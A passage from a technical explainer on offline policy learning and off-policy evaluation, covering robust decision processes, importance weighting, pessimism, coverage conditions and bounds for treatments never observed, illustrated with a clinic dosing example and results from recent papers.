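For the policy "continue for everyone", the worst case has the most side effects and gives a value of 0.55. For "stop for everyone", it has the fewest and gives 0.52. This set is trivially rectangular because it has only one uncertain probability. The worst case still depends on the policy because the harm from reaching a state depends on what the policy does there.

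Robust Markov decision processes describe such problems through states, actions and uncertain transitions between states. For rectangular sets, the standard solution works backwards. The best second decisions are to stop after a side effect and continue otherwise, with means of 0.6 and 0.8. Given those values, the worst side-effect rate is 50%, so the best policy's worst-case value is 0.70. This calculation finds the right policy, but only by choosing the later decisions first and then the worst earlier transition. Applying the 50% rate to "stop for everyone" would give a worst-case value of 0.55 instead of 0.52.

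### Should the set include unseen values?

Leaving out unseen values is reasonable if the new setting is much like the old one. Avery and colleagues accept that a KL set may be a good model when the uncertainty consists of small perturbations of the training data. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) looks for policies that do well in the worst of several environments, such as different hospitals. It assumes that the contexts have full support in every environment so that moving to a new one requires no extrapolation.

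If a hospital that treated only adults starts admitting children, that assumption fails. Enlarging a KL radius doesn't help, because it only gives more weight to the adults who did badly. The resulting estimate may be very conservative for adults and still overstate how well children will do.

Some values are unseen only because the records are very detailed. Grouping ages 55 to 64 into one band would make the KL divergence in the age example finite. The analyst would then be assuming that outcomes and treatment effects are similar throughout the band. Mu and colleagues warn that coarse groups can make the results too conservative, while very fine groups may contain too few records.

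Including unseen values is more realistic when they are likely to occur, but the bound is useful only if the analyst knows something about outcomes at those values. Otherwise the worst case can be so low that it rules out every policy that might produce an unseen value.

The choice also affects whether the analyst can solve for the worst case once instead of separately for each policy. If the analyst can measure the new mix of contexts, as Wang and colleagues suggest, and lets each pair's outcomes vary separately, one distribution is worst for every policy that makes a single decision per case. This holds whether or not the set includes new outcome values.

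| Uncertainty set | Can it give weight to unseen values? | Is one distribution worst for every policy? |
|---|---|---|
| KL limit on contexts and outcomes together (Blanchet and colleagues) | No | No |
| Other f-divergences | Depends on the divergence: no for chi-squared, yes for total variation | Not in general |
| KL limit on outcomes within each context (Wang and colleagues) | No | No, but one calculation per treatment is enough if policies don't randomise |
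| Factored KL limits (Mu and colleagues) | No | Yes for outcomes, no for the mix of contexts |
| Separate Wasserstein limits (Shen and colleagues) | Yes, given assumptions about outcomes there | Yes for outcomes, no for the mix of contexts |
| Limited hidden confounding (Jin and colleagues) | No | Yes, with two treatments and a fixed mix of contexts |
| Ranges for structural coefficients (Avery and colleagues) | Yes, if the ranges change what a treatment does | Only if one mechanism gives the lowest outcome at every value |
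| Rectangular sets over several decisions | Depends on the transitions allowed | No |

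## What happens when a new policy favours rarely seen treatments?

Even when one mechanism is worst for every policy, the statistical uncertainty about a policy's value depends on the policy. A new policy may rely on treatments that appear only a few times in the log. Positivity then holds and no treatment value is new, but a few records determine most of the estimate of its value.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

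At the three-dose clinic, the policy "none if mild, high if severe" gives no record a weight above 3.33. The policy "high for everyone" gives a weight of 20 to each mild patient who received the high dose. A log of 1,000 records has about 30 such patients, and these 3% of the records account for 60% of the total weight. Changing one of their health scores from 0 to 1 would raise the estimated value by 0.02.

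The effective sample size expresses this unevenness as a number of records:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

where wᵢ is the importance weight of record i. If m records have equal weights and the rest have zero, n_eff is m. Unequal weights make it smaller. With the expected counts for 1,000 records, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Records with non-zero weight | Σw | Σw² | Effective sample size |
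|---|---|---|---|---|
| None if mild, high if severe | 540 | 1,000 | 2,190 | 457 |
| High for everyone | 150 | 1,000 | 13,333 | 75 |

Evaluating "high for everyone" from this log is roughly as precise as running the policy on 75 patients. The basic importance-weighted estimate can be noisier, because the number of matching records also varies by chance. Even if every patient scored exactly the mean for their group and dose, the estimate's standard error would be about 0.025 for the first policy and 0.058 for the second.

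The effective sample size can be misleading if the rarest records are missing altogether. Suppose the clinic gave mild patients the high dose with probability 0.0005. A log of 1,000 records would have a 74% chance of containing no mild patient on the high dose. In such a log, the 120 severe patients on the high dose would all have the same weight, so the effective size for "high for everyone" would be 120. That is higher than 75, even though the log has no data on how mild patients respond to the high dose. An analyst could detect the problem by adding up the weights, which would total about 400 instead of 1,000.

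### Clipping the largest weights

A good outcome model reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. In *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the variance of each record's contribution to the doubly robust estimate scales with 1/π0(π(x)|x), the inverse propensity of the treatment that the new policy would choose.

Their remedy is to set a threshold τ. When the inverse propensity is at most τ, they use the doubly robust estimate. Above τ, they drop the weighted correction and rely on the outcome model alone. This lowers the variance but introduces bias if the model is wrong. For outcomes between 0 and 1, their upper bound on the mean squared error is

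P(1/π0 > τ)² + (2/n) E[(1/π0) · 1(1/π0 ≤ τ)] + 2/n

The first term is for bias and the second for variance. Under "high for everyone", the inverse propensity is 20 for 60% of patients and 3.33 for the rest. With 50 records, the first two terms add up to 0.53 if all the weights are kept and 0.41 if the weights of 20 are dropped. With 1,000 records, the sums are 0.03 and 0.36. Dropping the weights of 20 gives the smaller sum only below about 67 records. The bias term allows for the outcome model being wrong by the full range from 0 to 1, so an analyst with a good model might reasonably drop these weights in larger logs too.

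Earlier methods usually tuned the threshold on the data. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the best threshold for each policy, which lets them search over policies without a separate tuning step. When applied to marketing insurance products, their method achieved a higher expected profit than the methods they compared it with. However, their guarantee still depends on the candidate policy with the largest estimation error, and it assumes uniform overlap, although the floor η may be small.

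### Choosing by the estimate or by its lower bound

Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and in a log, treatment A averages 0.70 over 400 records and treatment B averages 0.80 over 4. An analyst who picks the treatment with the higher average will choose B.

Four records are weak evidence. A treatment that succeeds half the time will succeed in at least three of four patients 31% of the time, giving an estimated success rate of 0.75 or more. If ten such treatments are each tried on four patients, the chance that at least one appears to beat A is 98%. Each estimate is unbiased, but the analyst picks the highest, which tends to be too high.

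Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, explain the problem by splitting up the regret. (Ying Jin and Zhimei Ren also co-wrote the work on hidden confounding described earlier.) Let π\* be the best candidate policy and π̂ the one the analyst chooses. Then

V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V̂(π\*)] + [V̂(π\*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The first bracket is the estimation error for a single fixed policy. The last is the error for the chosen policy, which may have been chosen because its value was overestimated. Since any candidate might be chosen, the usual proofs bound the error for all of them, and so they assume uniform overlap.

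A lower confidence bound takes the number of records into account. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true mean of n independent outcomes between 0 and 1 is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

estimate − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

With δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 0.64 for A and 0.19 for B. An approach called pessimism chooses the option with the highest lower bound, which here is A.

More generally, suppose the estimate for each candidate π is within R(π) of its true value. If π̂ has the highest lower bound V̂(π) − R(π), then

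V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π\*) − R(π\*) ≥ V(π\*) − 2R(π\*)

The regret is therefore at most 2R(π\*), even if the log covers the other candidates poorly. The error bounds must hold for every candidate, but only the best policy's bound has to be narrow.

### Pessimism with known propensities

Jin and colleagues turn this argument into an algorithm called pessimistic policy learning. They assume unconfoundedness, outcomes between 0 and 1, known propensities and a class of deterministic policies of limited complexity. They don't require a minimum propensity. The algorithm computes a doubly robust estimate V̂(π) for each policy, measures its uncertainty by a quantity s(π), and chooses the policy with the highest value of

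V̂(π) − β s(π)

The quantity s(π) is the largest of three terms. Two of them are

(1/n) √( Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = π(xᵢ)) / π0(π(xᵢ)|xᵢ)² )

(1/n) √( Σᵢ 1 / π0(π(xᵢ)|xᵢ) )

and the remaining term is usually smaller. With the clinic's expected counts, both expressions equal 1/√n_eff, which is 0.047 for "none if mild, high if severe" and 0.115 for "high for everyone". The penalty is therefore larger for policies with a smaller effective sample size.

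The multiplier β makes the bounds hold for all the policies at once. In the theorem it must be at least

10 √( 2 ( d ln(nK²) + ln(16/δ) ) )

where K is the number of treatments and d is the Natarajan dimension. This dimension is the largest number of contexts for which the class can choose freely between two different treatments in each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is then at most 2β s(π\*). If the propensities of the best policy's choices are all at least C\*, the regret shrinks in proportion to √(d/(C\*n)), ignoring logarithms. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a faster rate over all problems of this kind.

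The guarantee for choosing the highest estimate has the same form, but the smallest propensity of any treatment in any context replaces C\*. At the clinic, this propensity is 0.05 instead of 0.30, so the bound is about 2.4 times as large.

The propensities must be known because the algorithm calculates the penalty directly from them. Estimated propensities are least reliable for rare treatments, where small errors matter most. Jin and colleagues leave this case for future work. Their guarantee therefore suits randomised experiments and automated systems better than ordinary hospital records. It also covers systems that change their logging policy as they learn, such as a website that gradually stops showing unpopular advertisements. The guarantee still holds if the propensities of poor choices become tiny, provided the best policy's choices remain common.

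*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Wan, Li and Wu, 2026) extends the approach to goals other than the mean, such as conditional value-at-risk, which averages the outcomes in one tail of the distribution. The method estimates the whole distribution of outcomes under each policy, bounds the error in that estimate, and converts the result into a bound on the chosen risk measure. The regret again depends on coverage of the best policy and shrinks at a rate of 1/√n.

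Wan and colleagues' conclusion that general risk measures add no statistical difficulty applies only to the rate at which the error bound shrinks as records are added. The bound also contains a factor L, which measures how sensitive the goal is to errors in the distribution. For outcomes between 0 and 1, L is 1 for the mean and 20 for an average over a 5% tail. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for the tail average could therefore take 400 times as many records.

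### What pessimism costs

Pessimism can lead the clinic to reject a good treatment because it is rare in the log. If B's true mean is 0.80, choosing A loses 0.10 per patient. B would have to keep its average of 0.80 over 58 records before its lower bound exceeded A's. If the clinic adopts "always A" in the meantime, the next log will contain no new records of B, and the clinic may never discover the mistake.

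The theoretical penalty can also be far too large for ordinary datasets. For the clinic's 1,000 records, with all policies allowed and δ = 0.05, β is about 69. The penalty for the best policy is 3.2, on a scale where no value can exceed 1. The algorithm would give severe patients the low dose because the clinic used it more often than the high dose. This would lose 0.08 in value. Guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 would take about 7.3 million records.

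Jin and colleagues suggest choosing β in practice by cross-validation, testing different values on held-out parts of the log. They report that pessimism helped in simulations and on 33 real datasets. In the clinic example, any β below 13 leads to the right policy if the estimated values are accurate. But a smaller β no longer satisfies the theorem's condition, and the held-out records have the same shortage of rare treatments as the rest of the log.

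Another option is to compare policies with a reference policy, such as the one already in use. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of learning from logs with many decisions, describes methods that maximise a lower bound on the improvement over the reference. If the reference is among the candidate policies and the true model is in the set the analyst considers, the learned policy is never worse than the reference.

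### Coverage over several decisions

In the earlier example, a coin toss decides each of ten choices between two treatments, so only about 1 patient in 1,024 matches a given policy throughout. A log of 1,000 patients therefore has an effective sample size of about one.

The log is much more informative if the patient's condition stays the same and each visit's outcome depends only on that visit's treatment. The roughly 5,000 visits with each treatment are then enough to estimate both means accurately. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to explain why most theory measures coverage of individual states and treatments instead of complete histories. A state, s, is the patient's condition at the time of a decision and must include everything from the past that affects what happens next.

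The coverage coefficient, or concentrability coefficient, is

C_π = max over (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a)

where d_π(s, a) is the share of visits with state s and treatment a under the policy π, usually with less weight on later visits, and d_D(s, a) is the share in the data. In the coin-toss example, C_π is 2 however many visits there are. When there is only one decision and the mix of contexts is unchanged, C_π is the largest importance weight, which is 3.33 or 20 for the two clinic policies.

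The maximum ratio can exaggerate the difficulty, because it may come from a very rare state. The average squared ratio is never larger than the maximum, and for a single decision it is the factor by which the weights reduce the effective sample size. In the earlier example where the propensity is the square root of the severity score, the ratio has no maximum, but its average square is only 2.

Mehrabi and Wager (2024) study this situation in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*. They cap the largest ratios in a doubly robust estimator. When the average squared ratio is finite, their estimator behaves in large samples as it would if the ratio had a maximum. When this average is infinite, the estimate still converges to the true value, but more slowly.

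All-policy coverage means C_π is bounded for every candidate policy, while single-policy coverage requires this for only one policy, usually the best. Jiang and Xie show that the guarantee for choosing the policy with the highest estimated value depends on the largest C_π among the candidates, while the pessimistic guarantee depends on C_π for the comparison policy. If the log covers the best policy poorly, the pessimistic guarantee still applies when the comparison is any other policy that the log covers well.

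The coefficient can be much larger for some policies than for others. Suppose each sequence of ten yes/no decisions leads to its own final state. No dataset can give all 1,024 states a share above 1/1,024, so at least one policy has a coefficient of 1,024 or more, even with ideal data. But if the log consists mostly of the best sequence, the coefficient for that sequence could be near 1. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions if the coefficient is infinite for the policy of interest.

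Applying pessimism is harder here than with a single decision, because C_π depends on how patients move between states, which the analyst doesn't know. Jiang and Xie describe a way to avoid calculating C_π. For each policy, the analyst keeps all the value functions that fit the data within a statistical tolerance and uses the lowest value any of them gives. The analyst then chooses the policy with the highest of these lowest values.

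### Errors in learned value functions

A value function Q(s, a) predicts the total future outcome after choosing treatment a in state s. Many methods learn it in repeated rounds, setting the target for each record to

immediate outcome + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later outcomes less weight.

Taking the maximum makes extrapolation error especially harmful. This is the error in a value function's predictions for state-treatment pairs that the log covers poorly or not at all. Suppose that at the second visit a common treatment has a value of 0.6 and a rare one has a true value of 0.4, but the model estimates the rare one at 0.9. The maximum is then 0.9, so the model also overestimates any first treatment that leads to this state. More records of the first visit won't correct the error.

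*A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), an introduction to this theory, describes pessimism as the usual remedy. One version subtracts a penalty that is larger for pairs with fewer records. Another trains two value functions and uses the lower prediction, which equals their average minus half the difference between them. This second penalty works only to the extent that the two functions disagree where data are sparse, and it is zero if both make the same mistake.

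Good coverage isn't always enough, even with unlimited data. Jiang and Xie cite a result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that repeated fitting can diverge even when the chosen family of functions contains the true value function. One example has only two states, which appear equally often in the data and always lead to the second state. Every outcome is zero, so the true value of each state is zero. The analyst's model predicts θ for the first state and 2θ for the second, so setting θ = 0 gives the right answer.

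In each round, the target for both states is 2γθ. The least-squares fit to these targets gives

new θ = 1.2γθ

With γ = 0.9, every round multiplies θ by 1.08, so a starting value of 1 grows to about 10 after 30 rounds and 100 after 60. The model can represent the correct answer but not the intermediate targets, which are equal for the two states.

A condition called Bellman completeness rules out this failure. It requires the update to turn every function in the family into a function that is also in the family. A larger family isn't necessarily safer, because each added function creates a new target that the family also has to contain.

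Che summarises which combinations of assumptions are enough. In the table below, "enough" means that the amount of data needed doesn't grow with the number of states and doesn't grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

| What the family of functions can represent | Coverage | Are the records complete histories? | Is this enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value function of every policy | All-policy | Not necessarily | No |
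| The value function of every policy | All-policy | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman completeness | All-policy | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Bellman completeness, with linear, non-random rewards | Single-policy | Not necessarily | Yes |
| The value function of one policy | Single-policy | Yes | No |

These families are linear, except in some of the negative results, which use more general ones. Complete histories matter because a dataset of separate steps can include situations that no policy could reach. Che's example is a cleaning robot whose data include steps recorded after someone placed it on a shelf. The learner can't tell that these situations never arise in normal use, and the data from them can distort its estimates for other situations.

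### Sampling error and changed mechanisms

A pessimistic learner and a learner that is robust to changed mechanisms both choose the policy with the highest lower bound. The pessimistic bound allows for uncertainty about the process that produced the log, while the robust bound allows for that process changing in future. Jiang and Xie point out that research on robust decision processes usually takes the uncertainty set as given, but offline learning has to construct it from the data.

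The clinic's log contains 120 records of severe patients who received the high dose, with a mean outcome of 0.7. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of 0.59, which would rise to 0.69 with 12,000 records and the same mean. If the drug's effect could change enough to lower the future mean to 0.4, more records from before the change won't rule that out. Allowing for both a fall of up to 0.3 and sampling error gives a lower bound of 0.29 with 120 records and 0.39 with 12,000.

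If the same mechanism is worst for every policy, we need to find it only once. But each policy still needs its own allowance for sampling error, because that allowance depends on how often the log contains the policy's choices.

Rare treatments can also distort the uncertainty set. Suppose five clinics each have 24 severe patients on the high dose, the true mean score is the same at every clinic, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected gap between the highest and lowest clinic averages is still about 0.095. Once Avery and colleagues' method treats a variable as uncertain, its ranges would include this chance variation as if the mechanism differed between clinics. With 2,400 such patients at each clinic, the expected gap would fall to about 0.01.

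## What can be bounded when a treatment value was never observed?

Suppose the doctors at the three-dose clinic had never given a severe patient the high dose, and had instead given 20% of severe patients no dose and 80% the low dose, with the same mean outcomes as before, 0.2 and 0.5. The log would then have no evidence about how the policy "none if mild, high if severe" performs for severe patients.

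The analyst can still bound the policy's value because health scores lie between 0 and 1. Mild patients contribute 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Severe patients contribute at least 0.4 × 0 = 0 and at most 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. The policy's value is therefore between 0.48 and 0.88.

### Bounds from the outcome range alone

The same reasoning works for any policy. Split its value into the part that comes from treatments the logging policy could have chosen and the part that comes from treatments it never chose:

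V(π) = V_seen(π) + V_unseen(π)

The log identifies V_seen, which the analyst can estimate by importance weighting or with a doubly robust estimator. Let q(π) be the probability that the policy chooses an unseen pair of context and treatment:

q(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_{a: π0(a|x) = 0} π(a|x)

If every outcome lies between ℓ and u, then

V_seen(π) + ℓ q(π) ≤ V(π) ≤ V_seen(π) + u q(π)

Economists call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski, who published such bounds in 1990. Their width is (u − ℓ) q(π), the outcome range times the probability of choosing an unseen pair. At the clinic this is 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. A population in which every severe patient scores 0 on the high dose would produce the same log as one in which they all score 1, so no narrower bounds are valid without a further assumption.

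A larger log gives more accurate estimates of V_seen and q, but the width of the interval stays at 0.4. A more cautious policy narrows the interval. If the policy gives the high dose to only 10% of severe patients and the low dose to the rest, the value lies between 0.66 and 0.70.

Positivity for the target policy means that q(π) = 0, so the two bounds meet and the log identifies the policy's value exactly. An analyst can then ignore unseen treatment values because the policy never chooses them and they contribute nothing to its value. This argument covers only the policy's choices, and changed mechanisms can still produce unseen values.

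### Limiting how fast outcomes change with the dose

Most analysts would assume more than that the outcome lies between 0 and 1. A pharmacologist might be confident that one dose step changes severe patients' mean outcome by at most 0.3. The low dose gives a mean of 0.5, so the high dose would then give between 0.2 and 0.8. Another plausible assumption is that a higher dose never lowers the mean outcome.

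| Assumption | Severe patients' mean on the high dose | Value of "none if mild, high if severe" |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes lie between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.48 to 0.88 |
| At most 0.3 change per dose step | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| More of the drug never does harm | 0.5 to 1 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| Both of the last two | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.68 to 0.80 |

For severe patients, the low dose has a value of 0.68, which can be identified from the log. Under the 0.3 limit, the high dose has a worst-case value of 0.56, so robust learning chooses the low dose.

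A different limit on the change per dose step wouldn't alter the choice. The lower bound for an unseen dose is some seen dose's mean minus an allowance for the distance between them, so it can't exceed the best seen mean. An analyst who limits only the rate of change between doses will therefore never prefer an unseen dose on worst-case value. To justify the high dose, the analyst needs either an assumption about the direction of the effect, such as that raising the dose never does harm, or evidence from other patients.

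Minimising the largest regret gives a different answer. With a range of 0.2 to 0.8, either dose could fall 0.12 short of the better choice. Tossing a coin to choose the dose for each severe patient reduces the largest regret to 0.06 and starts to produce the missing records.

### Using outcomes from similar patients

Even if one kind of patient never received a treatment, similar patients may have. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) uses this similarity to derive bounds. It assumes that each treatment's mean outcome is L-Lipschitz in the context, meaning the mean changes by at most L per unit of distance between two contexts.

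Suppose another clinic scores severity from 1 to 6. It always gives the low dose for scores of 1 to 3 and the high dose for scores of 4 to 6.

| Severity score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | low | low | low | high | high | high |
| Mean outcome | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

No patient with a score of 3 received the high dose, but the results for patients with other scores bound their mean outcome under it. With L = 0.1 per point, the high-dose results at score 4 put this mean between 0.60 and 0.80. The results at score 5 put it between 0.46 and 0.86, and those at score 6 put it between 0.32 and 0.92. All three ranges must hold, so the mean is between 0.60 and 0.80. Even the lower bound is better than the 0.54 that the same patients get from the low dose. Smoothness across patients can therefore justify a treatment that nobody with that score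 received, which smoothness across doses could not do.

In general, the lower bound for a treatment at an unseen context x is

max over j of [ μ̂(xⱼ) − L d(x, xⱼ) ]

where j runs over the records whose contexts had some chance of the treatment, μ̂ is the fitted mean outcome, and d is distance. If outcomes can't fall below ℓ, the bound is ℓ whenever the formula gives less. The upper bound takes the smallest value of μ̂(xⱼ) + L d(x, xⱼ). The method averages these bounds over the unseen part of the policy and adds the estimate of V_seen.

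This formula solves the linear programme that Khan and colleagues start from, which chooses a mean outcome for every record, subject to the Lipschitz limit for every pair of records. With 10,000 records, that is about 50 million constraints. But constraints between two unseen contexts are redundant, because the triangle inequality guarantees that going through another unseen context never gives a tighter bound. In the example, the high dose's lower bound at a score of 2 is 0.50, whether the analyst works directly from score 4 or goes through the bound at score 3.

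The bounds are sharp, meaning that the assumption supports no narrower ones even with unlimited data, but estimating them can take a lot of data. With n records and d covariates, the mean squared error shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(d+2)), and no method can do much better over all Lipschitz functions. With five covariates, halving the typical error takes 128 times as many records. For Manski bounds it takes only four times as many, because they don't require estimating the outcome function. The slow rate also rules out the standard confidence intervals.

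One experiment used 1,299 records from a yeast classification dataset, with eight covariates and four classes. The treatment was a guess at the class, and the outcome was 1 for a correct guess. The target policy drew its guesses from a fitted model's probabilities, and the logging policy used the same probabilities but set any below 0.05 to zero. The table gives the share of trials in which the true value fell within the bounds, with a tolerance of 0.01.

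| Limit L | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| None (Manski bounds) | 75% | 96% | 99% |

Outcomes of 0 and 1 satisfy the Manski bounds' assumption by construction, but the bounds still missed the true value in a quarter of the small samples because they don't account for sampling error in V_seen. At L = 1 and L = 2, the fitted model itself usually changed faster than L allowed in the larger samples, so no outcome function satisfied the constraints and the method returned no bounds. The bounds at L = 5 did well, but that limit is a weak assumption, since a difference of 0.2 in a single covariate is enough to allow any change between 0 and 1.

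The other experiment used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose featured articles at random. Khan and colleagues simulated a more selective logging policy that showed some users only the more promising half of the articles. They then bounded the click rate of policies that would show all the articles to more of those users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the records involved unseen pairs. With L = 1, the intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than the Manski bounds. A fitted model used without bounds overestimated the click rate, and the error grew as the policy differed more from the logging policy.

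### Learning from a deterministic rule

The clinic with six severity scores uses a deterministic rule, so any change to it violates positivity. Public agencies often use such rules because they are transparent. Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues (2025) study how to improve these rules in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*. They use a field experiment on risk scores that US judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial.

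Their approach bounds outcomes wherever a new rule would depart from the old one, then chooses the rule with the highest worst-case value. The old rule is among the candidates, and its value has no unseen part. If the true outcomes satisfy the assumptions, it follows that

V(new) ≥ worst-case value of new ≥ worst-case value of old = V(old)

so the new rule can't be worse. If the analyst assumes nothing beyond the outcome range, no departure looks worthwhile and the method keeps the old rule. With finite data, the fitted means contain errors, so the method uses a confidence band that covers the whole outcome function at once. This limits the probability of choosing a worse rule. It also makes the bounds wider than evaluation alone requires: in the yeast data, Khan and colleagues found intervals from this approach 43% to 58% wider than their own.

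The new rule can satisfy the safety guarantee and still be far from the best rule. The *Supplemental Appendix to "Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation"* shows that regret is at most the width of the bounds on the cases where the best rule departs from the old one. If 10% of the clinic's patients have a score of 3, the best rule changes only their dose, and L is 0.24, the high dose's mean for them could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.94, a width of 0.48, so the regret is at most 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.048.

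In the pre-trial application, one part of the instrument adds up points and flags a defendant as a risk for new violent crime at 4 points or more. The data therefore contain no outcomes for unflagged defendants with 4 or 5 points. In the 2021 draft of *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, the safe rule raised the threshold from 4 to 6. This result relies on outcomes for unflagged defendants with at most 3 points, and on a limit to how much each additional point can change those outcomes. The researchers set the limit at three times the largest observed jump.

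At the six-score clinic, setting L to three times the largest jump between neighbouring scores could lead to either decision, depending on which dose the jump is taken from. The high dose is worth extending to patients with a score of 3 if L is below 0.16, since 0.70 − 0.16 = 0.54. The largest jump among patients on the high dose is 0.04, which gives an L of 0.12, so the clinic would extend the high dose. Among patients on the low dose, the largest jump is 0.08, which gives an L of 0.24, so the clinic would keep its current rule.

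### When a treatment is rare instead of absent

Manski bounds widen abruptly when a propensity reaches zero. If one severe patient in 10,000 had received the high dose, q would be zero and the bounds would have no width, even though a typical log would contain almost no records of severe patients receiving that dose. Analysts often drop cases with very small propensities, which is called trimming. This makes the estimate more stable but changes the population it describes.

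*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) still targets the average effect over everyone and measures how misleading trimming could be. It compares two treatments and splits the average effect into one part for people whose propensities for both treatments exceed a threshold and another for everyone else. It uses an ordinary confidence interval for the first part and the worst case over all L-Lipschitz outcome functions for the second.

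The worst-case interval starts from a weighted average of recorded outcomes, with the weights chosen to make the interval as short as possible. In effect, it fills in each missing outcome from similar people who received the other treatment. Using only the closest people keeps the bias small but leaves more noise. The interval is

estimate ± c × standard error

where c depends on the ratio of the largest possible bias to the standard error. For a 95% interval, c is 1.96 if there is no bias and about 2.65 if the largest bias equals the standard error. To cover the overall effect, the analyst adds the endpoints of two 97.5% intervals, one for each group.

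Ma and colleagues tested this on data from a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people bonuses for finding work. They used 539 people from two of the experiment's groups, with 60 covariates and the log of time unemployed as the outcome. The randomised comparison gave an effect of −0.2. They then simulated observational datasets by giving extreme propensities, some as low as 0.005, to the people with the largest or smallest predicted effects, so these were the people trimming removed.

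As overlap worsened, the trimmed interval contained the true effect less often. The worst-case interval, with L = 0.32, contained the true effect for the poorly covered people in all 100 runs at each level of overlap. Because a 95% interval needs to contain the true effect in only 95% of runs, this one was wider than necessary, but it was still much narrower than the interval from applying the worst-case method to the whole dataset.

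The width of the worst-case interval doesn't depend on the outcomes, so an analyst can calculate it before collecting new data and use it to decide where to collect. In one simulation, people near the middle and both ends of a covariate's range had poor overlap. Collecting new records from the ends left a worst-case interval 0.02 wide, compared with 0.10 for the middle. The ends benefited more because they had well-covered people on only one side, while the middle had them on both sides and so already had some information. The ordinary trimmed interval contained the true effect in 90% of runs after sampling at the ends, but in only 5% after sampling in the middle.

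### Policies that shift continuous treatments

For modified treatment policies such as the pesticide reductions mentioned earlier, Koo and colleagues define a region of treatments and covariates that the data cover adequately, for instance the smallest convex shape containing all the records. Inside it, they use the fitted outcome model. For each person whom the policy moves outside, they choose an anchor, a point inside the region, and bound the person's mean outcome by

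mean at the anchor ± L × distance to the anchor

The nearest anchor gives the narrowest interval from a single comparison. With one continuous variable, no other available interval is narrower, but with several, using all possible anchors can narrow it further. Suppose a policy moves someone one unit outside a straight edge, L is 0.5, and the nearest anchor has a mean of 0.6. The lower bound is then 0.10. If another anchor, half a unit further along the edge, has a mean of 0.8, it is 1.12 units away and raises the lower bound to 0.24.

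Koo and colleagues nevertheless use a single anchor per person, because this makes the width easy to interpret and confidence intervals easier to derive. They also have to move the anchors slightly inwards, because the nearest anchors all lie exactly on the edge of the region. The edge has zero probability under the data distribution, so the usual theory for confidence intervals does not apply there. A smaller shift gives tighter bounds but less stable estimates, so they report an interval that is valid across five shift sizes.

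In simulations with 500 to 5,000 records and a 30% cut in one of two treatments, these 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time in every setting. Intervals from the standard method, which relies on the fitted model everywhere, contained it between 60% and 98% of the time, and their coverage didn't improve steadily with more data.

The pesticide data come from 259 mothers in a Californian cohort, and the outcome is high blood pressure. Cutting all seven pesticide classes by up to 20% kept at least 97% of the mothers inside the covered region, so the two methods nearly agreed. Cutting only neonicotinoids by 5% moved a quarter of them outside, and cutting them by 20% moved nearly half. The standard method found a protective effect for every cut, whatever its size. With L = 0.15, which allows the probability of high blood pressure to change by up to 15 percentage points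 per standard deviation, the new intervals excluded zero only for cuts below 5%, where the estimated effects were negligible.

The apparent benefit of larger cuts therefore depended on the fitted model's predictions for unseen combinations. However, Koo and colleagues built the region used for the new intervals from the full sample, which their formal guarantee doesn't cover. When they built it as the theory requires, the intervals became 4 to 28 times wider.

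### Where does the smoothness limit come from?

All four methods depend on L, and all four look to the covered part of the data for guidance.

| Work | How it chooses L |
|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | At least the fitted model's steepest slope between two covered records, then a range of larger values |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | Three times the largest observed jump |
| Ma and colleagues | For each covered record, a high percentile of its slopes to the others (80th to 95th), then the largest of these |
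| Koo and colleagues | The same calculation with the 99th percentile, reported alongside smaller and larger values |

The data can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough. At the three-dose clinic, severe patients' mean outcome rises from 0.2 with no dose to 0.5 with the low dose, so the log rules out any L below 0.3 per step. Suppose the high dose is toxic for severe patients and gives a mean of 0.1. The drop from the low dose is then 0.4, and the policy is worth 0.52, below the supposed worst case of 0.56, yet the log would be the same. Doctors often avoid high doses because of toxicity, so the gap in the log may itself be a sign that outcomes change faster there.

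A limit can also be consistent with a small log but not with a larger one. In the yeast experiment, the fitted model satisfied L = 2 in every sample of up to 4,000 records, but in only 11% of samples of 10,000. This is probably partly because the fitting method flattens the model more when there are few records.

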